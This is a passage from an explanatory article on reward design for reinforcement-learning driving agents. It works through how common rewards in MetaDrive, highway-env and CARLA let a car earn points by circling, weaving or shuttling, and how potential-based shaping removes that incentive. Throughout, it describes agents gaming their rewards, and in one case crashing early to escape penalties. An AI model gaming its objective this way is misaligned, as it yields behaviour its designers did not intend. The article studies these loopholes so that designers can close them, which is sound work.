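The eight teams' reports show that they tuned their rewards by trial and error, but not that they found and removed loops. Knox and colleagues qualify that explanation with a "perhaps". Many driving tasks may also leave little room for circling. If the episode ends when the car strays too far from the centre of its lane, as in the Donkey Car simulator, a car with a wide turning circle may never complete a loop. Both explanations could be true, and the published papers don't contain enough information to separate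 them.

Trial and error is also less likely to catch a subtle loophole. Knox and colleagues give the example of a racing-game agent by Jaritz and colleagues that always tried to stay in the centre of the track. The reward encouraged this, but staying in the centre kept the car from taking the best line. The car still got round the track, so the fault was much less conspicuous than circling would have been. Mild weaving could go unnoticed for the same reason.

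A reward can be flawed even if no loops appear. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping rewards. None of the eight explicitly separated these from the reward that defined the task, or discussed a guarantee that shaping would leave the best policy unchanged. Some of the rewards had worse problems, such as giving a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

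The record therefore gives little indication of how often circling and oscillation occur. Finding no cases in 19 papers is weak evidence that they are rare even in published work. If the papers were a random sample, either behaviour could still appear in up to about 15% of papers, at the 95% confidence level. But the sample was not random, and a count of published agents leaves out those that researchers corrected or abandoned.

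Collections of failures have the opposite bias. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020 and call such behaviours common. But their collection leaves out the attempts that went well, so it can't be used to estimate a rate. There may be very many attempts. Thousands of users have designed their own reward functions on AWS DeepRacer, Amazon's platform for small self-driving race cars, and most of their failed training runs were probably never reported publicly.

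Published rewards are also hard to check for loops that their designers missed. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to get the details from the authors.

A reward that produced no loops during tuning may still produce them later. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward, which gives it more time to find a loophole. They also warn that a reward tuned in one setting may have unknown effects in another. For example, a car that never circled on narrow roads might start circling in a car park. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so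 a reward that seemed safe with an older algorithm needs checking again with a newer one.

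## Which driving rewards leave the loophole open, and what partly closes it?

A designer can look for positive loops without training an agent, by adding up the reward over one closed lap. Several of the most common driving rewards give a positive total for every lap. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites eight works that reward speed, five that reward distance driven, five that set a fixed target speed and two that reward acceleration. None of these terms depends on the destination's location, so a car can collect them while driving away from it. Only two of the cited works reward getting closer to the goal.

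### What one lap pays

The totals below are calculated for one lap of length C on a straight road wide enough to turn round in. The car drives at a steady speed v, each step lasts Δt, and α is the angle between the car's heading and the road. In every row, driving one metre straight towards the goal earns 1 point, plus a speed bonus in the last row.

| Reward | Formula per step | One lap pays |
|---|---|---|
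| Speed, or distance driven | vΔt | C |
| Target speed, held throughout | a fixed sum | C |
| Speed along the road | vΔt cos α | 0 |
| Speed along the road, negatives set to zero | vΔt max(0, cos α) | C/π, about 0.32C |
| Straight-line approach to the goal | distance before − distance after | 0 |
| Approach, negatives set to zero | max(0, distance before − distance after) | about 0.32C |
| Progress along the road, plus speed with weight c | vΔt cos α + cvΔt | cC |

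Rewards that total zero over a full circle subtract as much for driving back as they add for driving forward. A reward for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal does this on any road layout, but it also penalises a car whose route first leads away from the goal. If a target-speed reward consists only of penalties for deviating, circling at the target speed earns zero, which is the most any drive can earn. Rewards for acceleration add up to the change in speed, so a lap that ends at its starting speed earns nothing, unless the designer rewards speeding up and doesn't penalise braking.

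The last row shows why adding a progress term to a speed reward doesn't close the loophole. The progress term sums to zero over a lap, leaving only the speed term. A heavier progress term increases the reward for driving straight relative to circling, but the agent is still rewarded for each lap.

Multiplying speed by direction is safer than adding the two, provided the signs are right. Knox and colleagues list a racing reward by Jaritz and colleagues, v(cos α − d), where d is the distance from the middle of the road. If v is the car's total speed, circling loses points. But Knox and colleagues define v as the velocity along the lane, which is negative when the car drives the wrong way. Both v and (cos α − d) are then negative, so their product is positive, as with the Jetbots. By calculation, a circle centred on the road earns half as much as straight driving. The racing agents could not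 exploit this because the episode ended when they went the wrong way.

*Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2021) goes further and subtracts for sideways motion as well:

reward = speed × (cos β − |sin β| − offset)

Here β is the angle between the car and the road, and the offset is the distance from the centre in metres. Over a full circle the cosine averages zero and |sin β| averages 0.64, so each circle loses reward even without the offset penalty. However, a car more than a metre off centre loses reward even when it points straight down the road. Standing still earns zero, which is more than the car earns while driving round a parked car.

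A reward that checks direction can also include a speed term. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) trains a small two-wheeled robot. One of its rewards counts only distance along the right-hand lane. Another rewards the robot for facing the right way and adds a term for the speed of whichever wheel turns faster, so that the robot loses no reward on bends. A robot pivoting on one wheel would receive that second term in full. The penalty for facing the wrong way is small, so whether pivoting gives a net reward depends on how the designer scales the two terms.

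### Speed terms in MicroRacer and MetaDrive

MicroRacer does not check direction. Asperti and Del Brutto's agent has no information about its position or direction relative to the track, and a car lapping the wrong way would earn as much reward as one lapping the right way. Physical limits prevent small circles. The simulator restricts the turning angle at high speed and ends the episode with a penalty if the car goes too slowly. Roughly, if the car's sideways acceleration is capped at a, its tightest circle at speed v has a radius of v²/a. The minimum speed therefore sets the smallest possible circle, which does not fit on a narrow track. Users can widen the track and switch off both limits.

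Asperti and Del Brutto also describe CarRacing-v0, a racing environment with a safer reward. The reward divides 1,000 points equally among the tiles of the track and subtracts 0.1 per frame, and the episode ends when the car has visited every tile. If each tile gives points only once, as the fixed total implies, a second lap over the same tiles only loses points.

MetaDrive, another driving simulator, rewards both progress and speed. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, its standard reward gives 1 point per metre gained along the lane, subtracts 1 per metre lost, and adds 0.1 × speed/(80 km/h) at every step. The code multiplies both the progress and speed terms by a flag called "positive_road", which equals 1 whenever the car is in one of the route's current lanes, whichever way the car is pointing.

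A car circling within those lanes at 36 km/h therefore earns 0.045 points per step from the speed term. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, that is about 4% of what straight driving earns. But for a car about to reach its destination, the alternative to circling is the arrival bonus, which is 10 points by default. By the threshold derived earlier, the bonus must exceed 0.045/(1 − γ), which is 4.5 points at γ = 0.99 and 15 at γ = 0.997. The default bonus is therefore large enough at γ = 0.99 but too small at γ = 0.997.

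*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* trains agents in MetaDrive at γ = 0.997 with the same two reward terms and weights. It describes the multiplier as an indicator of "correct driving direction". If this is MetaDrive's own flag, the car receives the speed reward throughout a lap, as before. If it instead tests the car's heading and is zero when the car faces the wrong way, it creates a different loophole. Because it also multiplies the progress term, the car would gain progress reward on the forward half of each lap and lose none on the way back.

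A third term probably closes the circling loophole in this reward by subtracting the car's distance from the lane centre divided by the lane's width. The speed term never exceeds 0.1 per step, so under the first reading a lap loses points once the car is on average more than a tenth of a lane off centre. Under the second reading, at 36 km/h with steps of a tenth of a second, the average offset would have to exceed about a third of a lane. The penalty does not prevent oscillation, because a car that can reverse could shuttle along the centre of its lane without incurring it. Under the first reading, that car would collect the speed term in both directions if the simulator counts reversing speed as positive.

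MetaDrive's ScenarioEnv, which measures progress along a recorded trip, has no speed term and adds penalties for heading, steering and distance from the recorded path. But its default settings replace any negative driving reward with zero, which MetaDrive describes as helpful for stabilising training. This brings back the fault of rewarding forward progress without penalising backward movement. The episode ends if the car strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path, so a car with a turning radius of 6 metres cannot complete a circle. However, a car that can reverse as fast as it drives forwards could drive back and forth in a straight line and earn reward at half the normal rate.

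### Forward speed in highway-env

The Farama Foundation maintains highway-env, a simple two-dimensional simulator whose standard task is to drive fast along a straight four-lane motorway among 50 other vehicles. There is no destination, and the episode lasts 40 seconds unless the car crashes. The reward once used the car's speed but now uses its forward speed, which is speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. A comment beside that line of code refers to issue 268 on the project's tracker. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) probably describe the same change under version 1.5 (March 2022), as a new "projection" of the velocity term, but give no reason for it.

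The code pays nothing for a forward speed of 20 m/s or less and the full speed reward at 30 m/s or more:

speed reward = (v cos θ − 20)/10, limited to between 0 and 1

*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, uses a port of this environment and gives the rest of the reward as 0.4 times the speed reward, plus up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, minus 1 for a collision.

Under the old version, a car circling at 30 m/s earned the full speed reward at every heading. Under the new one it earns 3 cos θ − 2 where that is positive, which is whenever the car points within θ₀ = 48.2 degrees (0.841 radians) of the road's direction. The average over a full circle is

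(3 sin θ₀ − 2θ₀)/π = (2.236 − 1.682)/π ≈ 0.18

So a circle still earns about 18% of the speed reward for driving straight, because the speed reward can't fall below zero. Without that limit, circling would average −2 per step, but a car stopped in a traffic jam would also get −2. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, forbids negative rewards because the agent may prefer to crash early and end its losses. The general formula on the same page still uses plain speed, so anyone who uses it in an environment with free steering brings back the original loophole.

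Driving straight still wins in the standard task. Both cars have 40 seconds, the straight one earns more than five times as much speed reward, and it loses nothing by continuing to drive. The 18% matters if a designer reuses the speed reward for a trip that ends on arrival. Without discounting or an arrival bonus, circling then earns more than arriving once the time limit is more than about 5.7 times as long as the direct trip takes.

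The default settings make that margin much thinner. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, the code adds 1 to the total and divides by 1.5, so a stationary car on the road receives 0.67 points per step, or 0.73 in the right-hand lane. Driving straight in the right-hand lane at 30 m/s earns 1 point, and circling earns between 0.71 and 0.78, depending on the lanes used. If the car had a destination, circling would earn more in total than driving straight there once it lasted about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the direct trip. The documentation states that shifting all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, which is true if every episode has the same length. When the agent can end the episode, the added constant rewards it for continuing.

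The heading in this code is an angle on the simulator's map, like a compass bearing, which works because the motorway runs straight along one axis. On a bending road, a car that follows its lane perfectly at 30 m/s stops earning any speed reward once the road has turned 48 degrees. On a ring road, a proper lap earns the same 18% as circling on the spot. The package's racetrack environment, where the road bends, instead rewards keeping to the lane centre (Farama Foundation, *Source code for highway_env.envs.racetrack_env*).

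A designer could instead measure the heading from the road's direction at the car's position. This fixes the compass problem but leaves a small loophole on bends, even if the reward has no lower limit of zero. Suppose a car drives forward round a 90-degree bend, 4 metres outside the centre line, then crosses over and drives back 4 metres inside it. The outer path is about 12.6 metres longer than the inner one (8 × π/2), so on each lap the car is rewarded for 12.6 metres that it has not advanced. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, this is about 8% of the distance driven, ignoring the turns at each end. MetaDrive's progress term has the same weakness if it measures position along whichever lane the car is in, since an outer lane is longer than an inner one.

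### Other obstacles to circling, and their costs

Many driving agents never circle because something other than the reward prevents it, most obviously a narrow road. A car with a turning radius of 6 metres needs a road about 14 metres wide to complete a circle, twice the width of an ordinary two-lane road. At 30 m/s, a real car with good grip would need about 230 metres. Narrow training roads don't remove the incentive to circle, though, and an agent trained only on them is poorly prepared for junctions and car parks.

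Ending the episode when the car leaves the road has a similar effect, because a circle that crosses the edge cuts off all later reward. But it can also encourage crashing. In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the car lost points in proportion to its distance from the lane centre, and it lost 10 points for leaving the track, which also ended the episode. When the reward had no speed term, the agent learned to crash as quickly as possible, because it lost fewer points that way than by driving on and accumulating penalties. Adding a reward for speed gave the car a reason to stay on the track and move. Circling also earns a speed reward, so this remedy relies on the track being too narrow for a loop. Ending episodes early also deprives the agent of practice at getting back onto the road.

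Lane-level actions prevent circling because no sequence of them can turn the car round. In highway-env's standard task, the agent can only change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and the simulator turns each choice into smooth steering. However, the agent never learns to steer, and the protection disappears if a researcher switches to continuous control. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) made this switch so that human experts could drive in highway-env, and ended episodes when the car left the road or drove on the wrong side.

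An agent with lane-level actions can still weave between lanes. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023) calls the highway-env reward misspecified because it doesn't penalize lane changes. Its experiment simulates a user who objects to more than two lane changes in five steps. Highway-env's roundabout task does penalize each lane change by 0.05, according to Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*. Penalizing every lane change also discourages those a car needs to overtake or leave the motorway.

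Short time limits reduce the reward a car can collect by looping. The roundabout task lasts 11 seconds and its highest target speed is 16 m/s, so a car covers at most about 176 metres. A limit this short rules out longer trips, and a car held up in traffic may run out of time even if it drives well. The limit also doesn't help much if the learning algorithm treats it as truncation, because the algorithm then counts reward from laps after the limit.

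### Why steering penalties also discourage turns

Few of the works that Abouelazm and colleagues cite penalise steering, although doing so seems to address the problem directly. Two penalise large steering angles and two penalise counter-steering, while nine leave comfort out of the reward altogether.

*Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a reward whose main terms, on an empty road at or below the desired 8 m/s, are

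v − 5α² − 0.2|α|v² − 0.1

where α is here the steering angle in radians and v is the car's "longitudinal speed". That phrase can mean speed along the road or along the car's own axis. If it means speed along the road, a full circle averages zero speed and loses points. If it means speed along the car's axis, gentle circles pay well. Driving straight at 8 m/s earns 7.9 points per step. Steering at 0.1 radians, which gives a circle of about 29 metres' radius for a car with 2.9 metres between its axles, earns 6.6. A further penalty of 1 for being out of the lane brings this down to 5.6, still 70% of the reward for driving straight.

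The penalty could be larger, but any penalty that makes the circle worthless also makes a bend with a 29-metre radius worthless while the car is on it, because both need the same steering angle. Under the existing weights, the steering terms already remove almost half of what the car would otherwise earn on a sharper turn, such as an 8-metre-radius turn at a junction taken at 5 m/s. If the road also continues straight ahead and nothing else in the reward favours the route, the car earns more by missing its turn.

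Steering penalties work better against weaving, because weaving gains little. The weave calculated earlier, 1 metre to each side every 20 metres, gains only 2.5%, while at 8 m/s these steering terms would remove roughly 30% of the reward per step.

Sometimes limits on steering do more to prevent circling than the penalty does. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the agent can steer only straight ahead or π/50 radians (3.6 degrees) to either side. The penalty is the sine of the steering angle, so it is at most 0.063 before weighting. But with the same distance between the axles, the tightest circle has a radius of about 46 metres, which is too wide for most roads and junctions.

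A steering penalty that depends on the navigation command can avoid punishing necessary turns. *CIRL* (2018) rewards speed and subtracts 20 points for steering sharply when the command is to go straight, but for a left or right turn it subtracts 15 only if the car steers the opposite way. A car under a standing command to turn left could therefore circle to the left without any steering penalty, provided it didn't touch the pavement or the opposite lane, each of which carries a 100-point penalty.

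*Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses separate rewards for acceleration and steering. The acceleration reward includes a term for approaching the target speed. The steering reward penalises deviation from the road's heading and the lane centre but does not reward speed, so steering in a circle gains nothing. However, the steering also gets little credit for a swerve that would keep the car moving past an obstacle.

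Most of these measures don't stop a car from circling a city block. The car stays on narrow roads, in its lane, facing the right way, and steers only at the corners. If each side of the block is 100 metres long, a reward for speed along the local direction of the road gives the car about as much for each lap as for driving 400 metres towards the destination. Penalising every deviation from the lane doesn't help, because the car stays in its lane. The reward can distinguish circling from progress only if it depends on which roads lead to the destination, which is why Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to reward road distance covered along the route.

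## How does potential-based shaping remove the incentive?

A designer can reward a car for approaching its destination without favouring loops, as long as every retreat costs what the matching approach earned. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general rule in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. For a car, minus the remaining distance is a natural choice. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives this on top of the base reward:

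F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the same discount factor the agent applies to its return. Adding F, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged whatever potential the designer picks.

### Why the route drops out

Suppose a trip passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The second shaping reward arrives one step later than the first and shrinks by γ, the third shrinks by γ², and the total is

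[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. The sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The states between the start and end of a trip don't affect its total shaping reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one place to another doesn't depend on the path. With discounting, the number of steps still matters, so two trips between the same two states earn the same shaping total if they take the same number of steps.

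Over a whole episode, the first term vanishes if the trip ends in a terminal state where the designer has set the potential to zero. It also vanishes if the trip goes on forever, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero while Φ stays bounded. (Shaping can fail when neither condition holds.) This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started and not on the length of the trip. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so a policy that was 5 points better than another is still 5 points better. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential is wrong.

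Klassen gives the proof one state at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It equals the expected value of the next reward R plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

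This is the same equation with the shaped reward R + F in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the action that was best before is still best.

The proof also suggests setting Φ(s) close to the best return available from s. If the two were equal, the best action would have an expected shaped reward of zero at every step and any worse action would have a negative one, so the agent could choose well by looking a single step ahead. Designers don't know those returns in advance, so they estimate them. Ng, Harada and Russell tested the idea on a grid where each step had a reward of −1 and a move went the intended way at least 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps still needed.

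### A loop worked by hand

On the same 1,000-metre road, a car covers 10 metres per one-second step. The potential Φ is minus the remaining distance in tens of metres, so it is −100 at the start and 0 at the destination. With 500 metres to go, the car drives forward for two steps and then back for two. If we ignore the time it needs to change direction, the potential goes from −50 to −49, −48, −49 and back to −50.

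With γ = 1, the shaping rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Approach and retreat cancel, and the lap earns nothing.

With γ = 0.99, the rewards look wrong:

| Step | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.99 × (−49) + 50 | 1.49 |
| Forward | 0.99 × (−48) + 49 | 1.48 |
| Back | 0.99 × (−49) + 48 | −0.51 |
| Back | 0.99 × (−50) + 49 | −0.50 |

The car earns about 1.5 points for each step forward and loses only about 0.5 for each step back. The discounted total for the lap is 1.97, so by the definition used so far this is a positive loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, explain the oddity by splitting the shaping reward in two:

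F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part is the progress, here +1 or −1. The second part is 1% of the remaining distance, added at every step whatever the car does. A car parked with 50 metres to go receives 0.5 per step, which over four steps comes to the same 1.97 after discounting.

The loop earns a positive total shaping reward but gives the car no advantage, because any other behaviour from the same point earns the same total. Comparison with a reward that doesn't penalise moving away from the goal makes this clearer. The totals are calculated with γ = 0.99 and no time limit, starting with 500 metres remaining.

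| | Potential-based shaping | Approach rewarded, retreat ignored |
|---|---|---|
| One lap | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Looping forever | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| Standing still forever | 50.0 | 0 |
| Driving to the destination | 50.0 | 39.5 |
| Driving there, plus 10 points for arriving | 56.1 | 45.6 |

The two rewards give almost the same number of points for looping but different numbers for driving on. Under potential-based shaping, the car collects 50 points whether it loops or drives on, so even 1 point for arriving would make driving on the better choice. When retreat carries no penalty, looping earns 11 points more than the drive, so 10 points for arriving are not enough.

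A car that circles back to where it started also earns no net shaping reward, because the potential depends only on the car's position. Weaving adds no shaping reward either, because a longer path to the destination still earns 50.

Two experiments on small grids, without cars, support this. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) put an agent in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner. When they added a bonus of 1 point for every move right or down, with no penalty for moving back, the agent got worse over 100 episodes as it learned to loop instead of heading for the goal. A second agent received the same bonus converted into differences in a learned potential, and it learned faster than an agent with no bonus.

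Khabibullaev and Dandekar used 9-by-9 grids divided by a wall or a strip of lava with one gap in it. They rewarded some agents for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring retreat. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in practically every test episode. With the same distance in the potential-based form, agents reached the goal in 97% of test episodes on the wall grid and 61% on the lava grid. (In another setup, a few potential-based agents got stuck in loops too, for reasons that are still unclear.)

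A potential can also replace rewards for waypoints. In a second grid task, Ng, Harada and Russell had the agent collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. As Klassen describes it, their potential rose by a fifth of the estimated total journey with each flag collected. Without discounting, touching an old flag again gives no reward because the count does not change, and a car shuttling over one waypoint would get none for the same reason. The state has to include the number of flags collected, because the potential must be a function of the state.

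### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the best policy in some environment with some base reward. A designer who knows nothing about how actions lead from state to state, or about the base reward, can therefore guarantee that the best policy is preserved only by using this form.

An added reward that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. The speed reward on the 1,000-metre road, for example, was harmless at γ = 0.99 once the arrival bonus was large enough. A designer who knows the task can check such cases one by one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

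The original proof assumed that any state might follow any other, but a designer may know that some transitions are impossible, such as a car jumping from one side of town to the other. Jenner and colleagues prove that even then, potential-based shaping is the only added reward with a guarantee, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them.

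The speed reward is closely related to potential-based shaping. Suppose every state on the road has potential −1/(1 − γ) and the destination has potential zero. The shaping reward is then 1 point for each step along the road and 1/(1 − γ) for the step that ends the trip. For a car that never changes speed, this equals the speed reward plus an arrival bonus at the threshold derived earlier. At that size, the bonus and the speed reward together do not change which policy is best.

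### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found another way to see why the agent can't farm this kind of reward. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate by a fraction of the error:

error = reward + γ × (best estimate in the next state) − (current estimate)

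One learner receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros in its table. Another receives no shaping, but its table starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s. When both drive from 500 to 490 metres before the destination, a step with zero base reward, their errors are equal: 1.49 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 1.49 for the first learner and 0 + 0.99 × (−49) − (−50) = 1.49 for the second.

The two errors are equal at this step, and Wiewiora proves by induction that they stay equal as long as both learners have the same experiences. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as nearly all such algorithms do, they also behave identically.

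The second learner never gets a reward for approaching the destination, so it cannot collect that reward by looping. It only starts with a guess about how good each place is, which experience gradually corrects. Potential-based shaping thus guides learning without changing the task. If the base reward already favours circling, shaping does not fix that.

A bad first guess can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on goal-reaching tasks, where estimates that start too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In the hand-worked example, the guess at 500 metres is −50, while the true value with a 10-point arrival reward is about 6. Even standing still turns out 0.5 points better than expected, so for a while the learner may prefer it to actions it hasn't tried.

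In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tests on the lava grid, the benefit of shaping depended on the choice of potential. Agents without shaping reached the goal in 76% of test episodes. The straight-line potential, which ignores the lava, gave no clear benefit. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised the success rate to 93%.

Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store their values in a table, and it extends to Sarsa and related methods. Most driving agents use neural networks, which are harder to initialize with chosen values. Adding the shaping reward may be a more practical way to give these agents the same initial guess about those values.

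### The original CARLA reward

Parr (2024) tells students in the lecture slides *Shaping* that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper. But eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for a zero steering angle, for overtaking and for keeping away from other vehicles among the common additions. It warns that these can change which behaviour earns the most reward, but finds that they are still effective in practice.

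The reward that came with the CARLA simulator is nearer to the theorem than most. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used it to train an agent to reach destinations in a small town:

r = 1000(d₍ₜ₋₁₎ − dₜ) + 0.05(vₜ − v₍ₜ₋₁₎) − 0.00002(cₜ − c₍ₜ₋₁₎) − 2(sₜ − s₍ₜ₋₁₎) − 2(oₜ − o₍ₜ₋₁₎)

Here v is the speed in km/h, c is the collision damage so far, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. The signs only make sense if d is the distance left to the goal in kilometres, though the paper describes it as the distance travelled towards the goal. Knox and colleagues describe the d term as progress along the shortest path, worth 1 point per metre.

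Every term is the difference between two successive values, so without discounting the intermediate values cancel, and the total reward for a trip depends only on the first and last values of d, v, c, s and o. A car that drives a lap, such as round a city block, and returns to the same place at the same speed earns nothing, because its distance to the destination by road is the same as at the start. It loses points if it hit something on the way.

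Whether the speed term rewards circling depends on its exact formula. The main text of the paper describes the reward as including speed, but the formula in its supplement uses the change in speed. With that formula, accelerating from rest to 60 km/h earns 3 points once, and braking to a stop loses them. If a researcher followed the main text and gave a reward of 0.05 times the speed at every step, a car travelling at 60 km/h would earn 3 points every tenth of a second, compared with 1.67 for progress. On a 1,000-metre route with CARLA's time limit of 360 seconds, circling would then earn about 10,800 points and driving directly to the destination about 2,800.

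The CARLA formula leaves out the γ in front of the new value, which Parr mentions people sometimes do. At γ = 0.99, which Dosovitskiy thinks the agent probably used, the reward for going forward and the penalty for going back then no longer cancel exactly, because a car that goes forward first gets the penalty later, when it is discounted more. The gain is small. By calculation, a loop that reaches 20 metres closer to the destination can earn at most 20 discounted points from the distance term, however often the car repeats it.

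Leaving out γ helps here because the CARLA reward has no separate bonus for arriving. The plain difference in distance equals the exact shaping reward minus 1% of the remaining distance at every step, and that deduction encourages the car to arrive sooner. If the designers had added γ and set the potential at the destination to zero, the distance term would have given the same total discounted reward for arriving as for circling forever.

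Telescoping also cancels penalties that should stay. A car that drives fully onto the pavement loses 2 points, and it gets them back when it leaves. After five seconds on the pavement, the net penalty at γ = 0.99 is about 0.8 points, less than the reward for one metre of progress. Collision damage, c, doesn't have this problem because it never decreases, but its weight may be far too small. Taking c to run from 0 to 1, Knox and colleagues calculate that a 1,000-metre drive earns 1,003 points if it succeeds, 501 if it ends in a crash halfway, and 0 if the car never sets off.

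The trained agent drove badly. In the town where it had trained, it completed 89% of straight trips but only 14% of trips to arbitrary destinations on empty roads. With traffic, it strayed onto the pavement about once every 750 metres and into the opposite lane about once every 180 metres. The reward may have contributed, because leaving the pavement or the opposite lane cancelled the penalty for entering it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead point to the difficulty of urban driving, the lack of task-specific tuning and the absence of techniques that help an agent generalise. They did not test a reward that penalised every step on the pavement.

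## When does potential-based shaping fail to stop it?

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the base reward, including bad ones. Suppose the car on the 1,000-metre road earns 1 point per step for speed, with γ = 0.99, no time limit and no arrival bonus. The designer adds shaping, with minus the remaining distance in tens of metres as the potential. By calculation, the discounted totals are:

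| | Speed reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling forever | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Driving to the destination | 63 | 100 | 163 |

Circling is still 37 points ahead, as it was before the shaping. A potential ten times as large would add 1,000 points to both rows. To make arriving the better choice, the designer has to change the base reward, for example with an arrival bonus above 100 points.

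Designers can easily miss this when they haven't decided which reward terms define the task and which are hints. Knox and colleagues judge that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed mixed hints, such as points for overtaking or for not changing lanes, into the reward. They recommend writing the task terms and the hints separately and, if possible, making the task terms match the measure the designer will use to judge the finished agent.

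A large arrival bonus can offset the incentive to delay created by a base reward given at every step. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trains a CARLA agent with a reward for the change in remaining route distance, plus rewards for keeping to a target speed and lining up with the route. The car receives the last two throughout a good drive, so it has a reason to prolong the drive. But on the longest routes, of 100 to 150 metres, the paper's formula gives an arrival bonus of 1,040 to 1,560 points. The reward per step is capped at 10, so at γ = 0.99 even receiving the maximum forever would give a discounted total of only 1,000. A car about to arrive therefore gains nothing by delaying. The agent reached the goal in all twenty test episodes on these routes.

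### Clipping and switches

If a designer replaces negative shaping rewards with zero, the car no longer loses points for retreating, and looping earns a net reward again. In the loop worked by hand earlier, the car had 500 metres to go and earned 1.49, 1.48, −0.51 and −0.50 points. Without the two negative rewards, repeating the loop forever earns 75 points. Driving to the destination still earns 50, because none of its rewards was negative. The arrival bonus would have to exceed about 41 points for driving there to earn more than looping.

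Clipping gains and losses at the same limit is safer, but a car can still earn points by driving back and forth at different speeds. Suppose the limit is 1 point per one-second step, which the car reaches at 10 metres per second. It advances 100 metres at that speed and earns 10 points, then drives back at 20 metres per second and loses only 5. Each round trip gains 5 points. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) describes a CARLA reward with a symmetric limit. Its other terms probably prevent the exploit, because the penalty for missing the target speed would exceed the gain from each round trip.

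Applying a shaping term in only some states can also create a loop. Saleem and Kim give no progress reward below 0.2 metres per second, so that a stationary car can't accumulate any. This also means that the car isn't penalised for retreating very slowly. But it has no reverse gear, so it could exploit this only by rolling backwards down a hill, and a penalty for idling starts after a second or two.

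The reward in *Think before Go* (2026), for a robot that has to find the place shown in a photograph, has a more serious gap. Within one metre of the goal, the robot earns a point for each radian it turns towards the photographed view and loses a point for each radian it turns away. Outside that circle, turning has no effect on the reward. In theory, the robot could enter facing the wrong way, turn round for about 3.1 points, drive out, turn round again without losing points and re-enter. There is a small penalty for each step, but without discounting, four laps would earn more than the 10 points for success unless the penalties added up to a substantial amount. The paper does not report this behaviour.

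### How the episode ends

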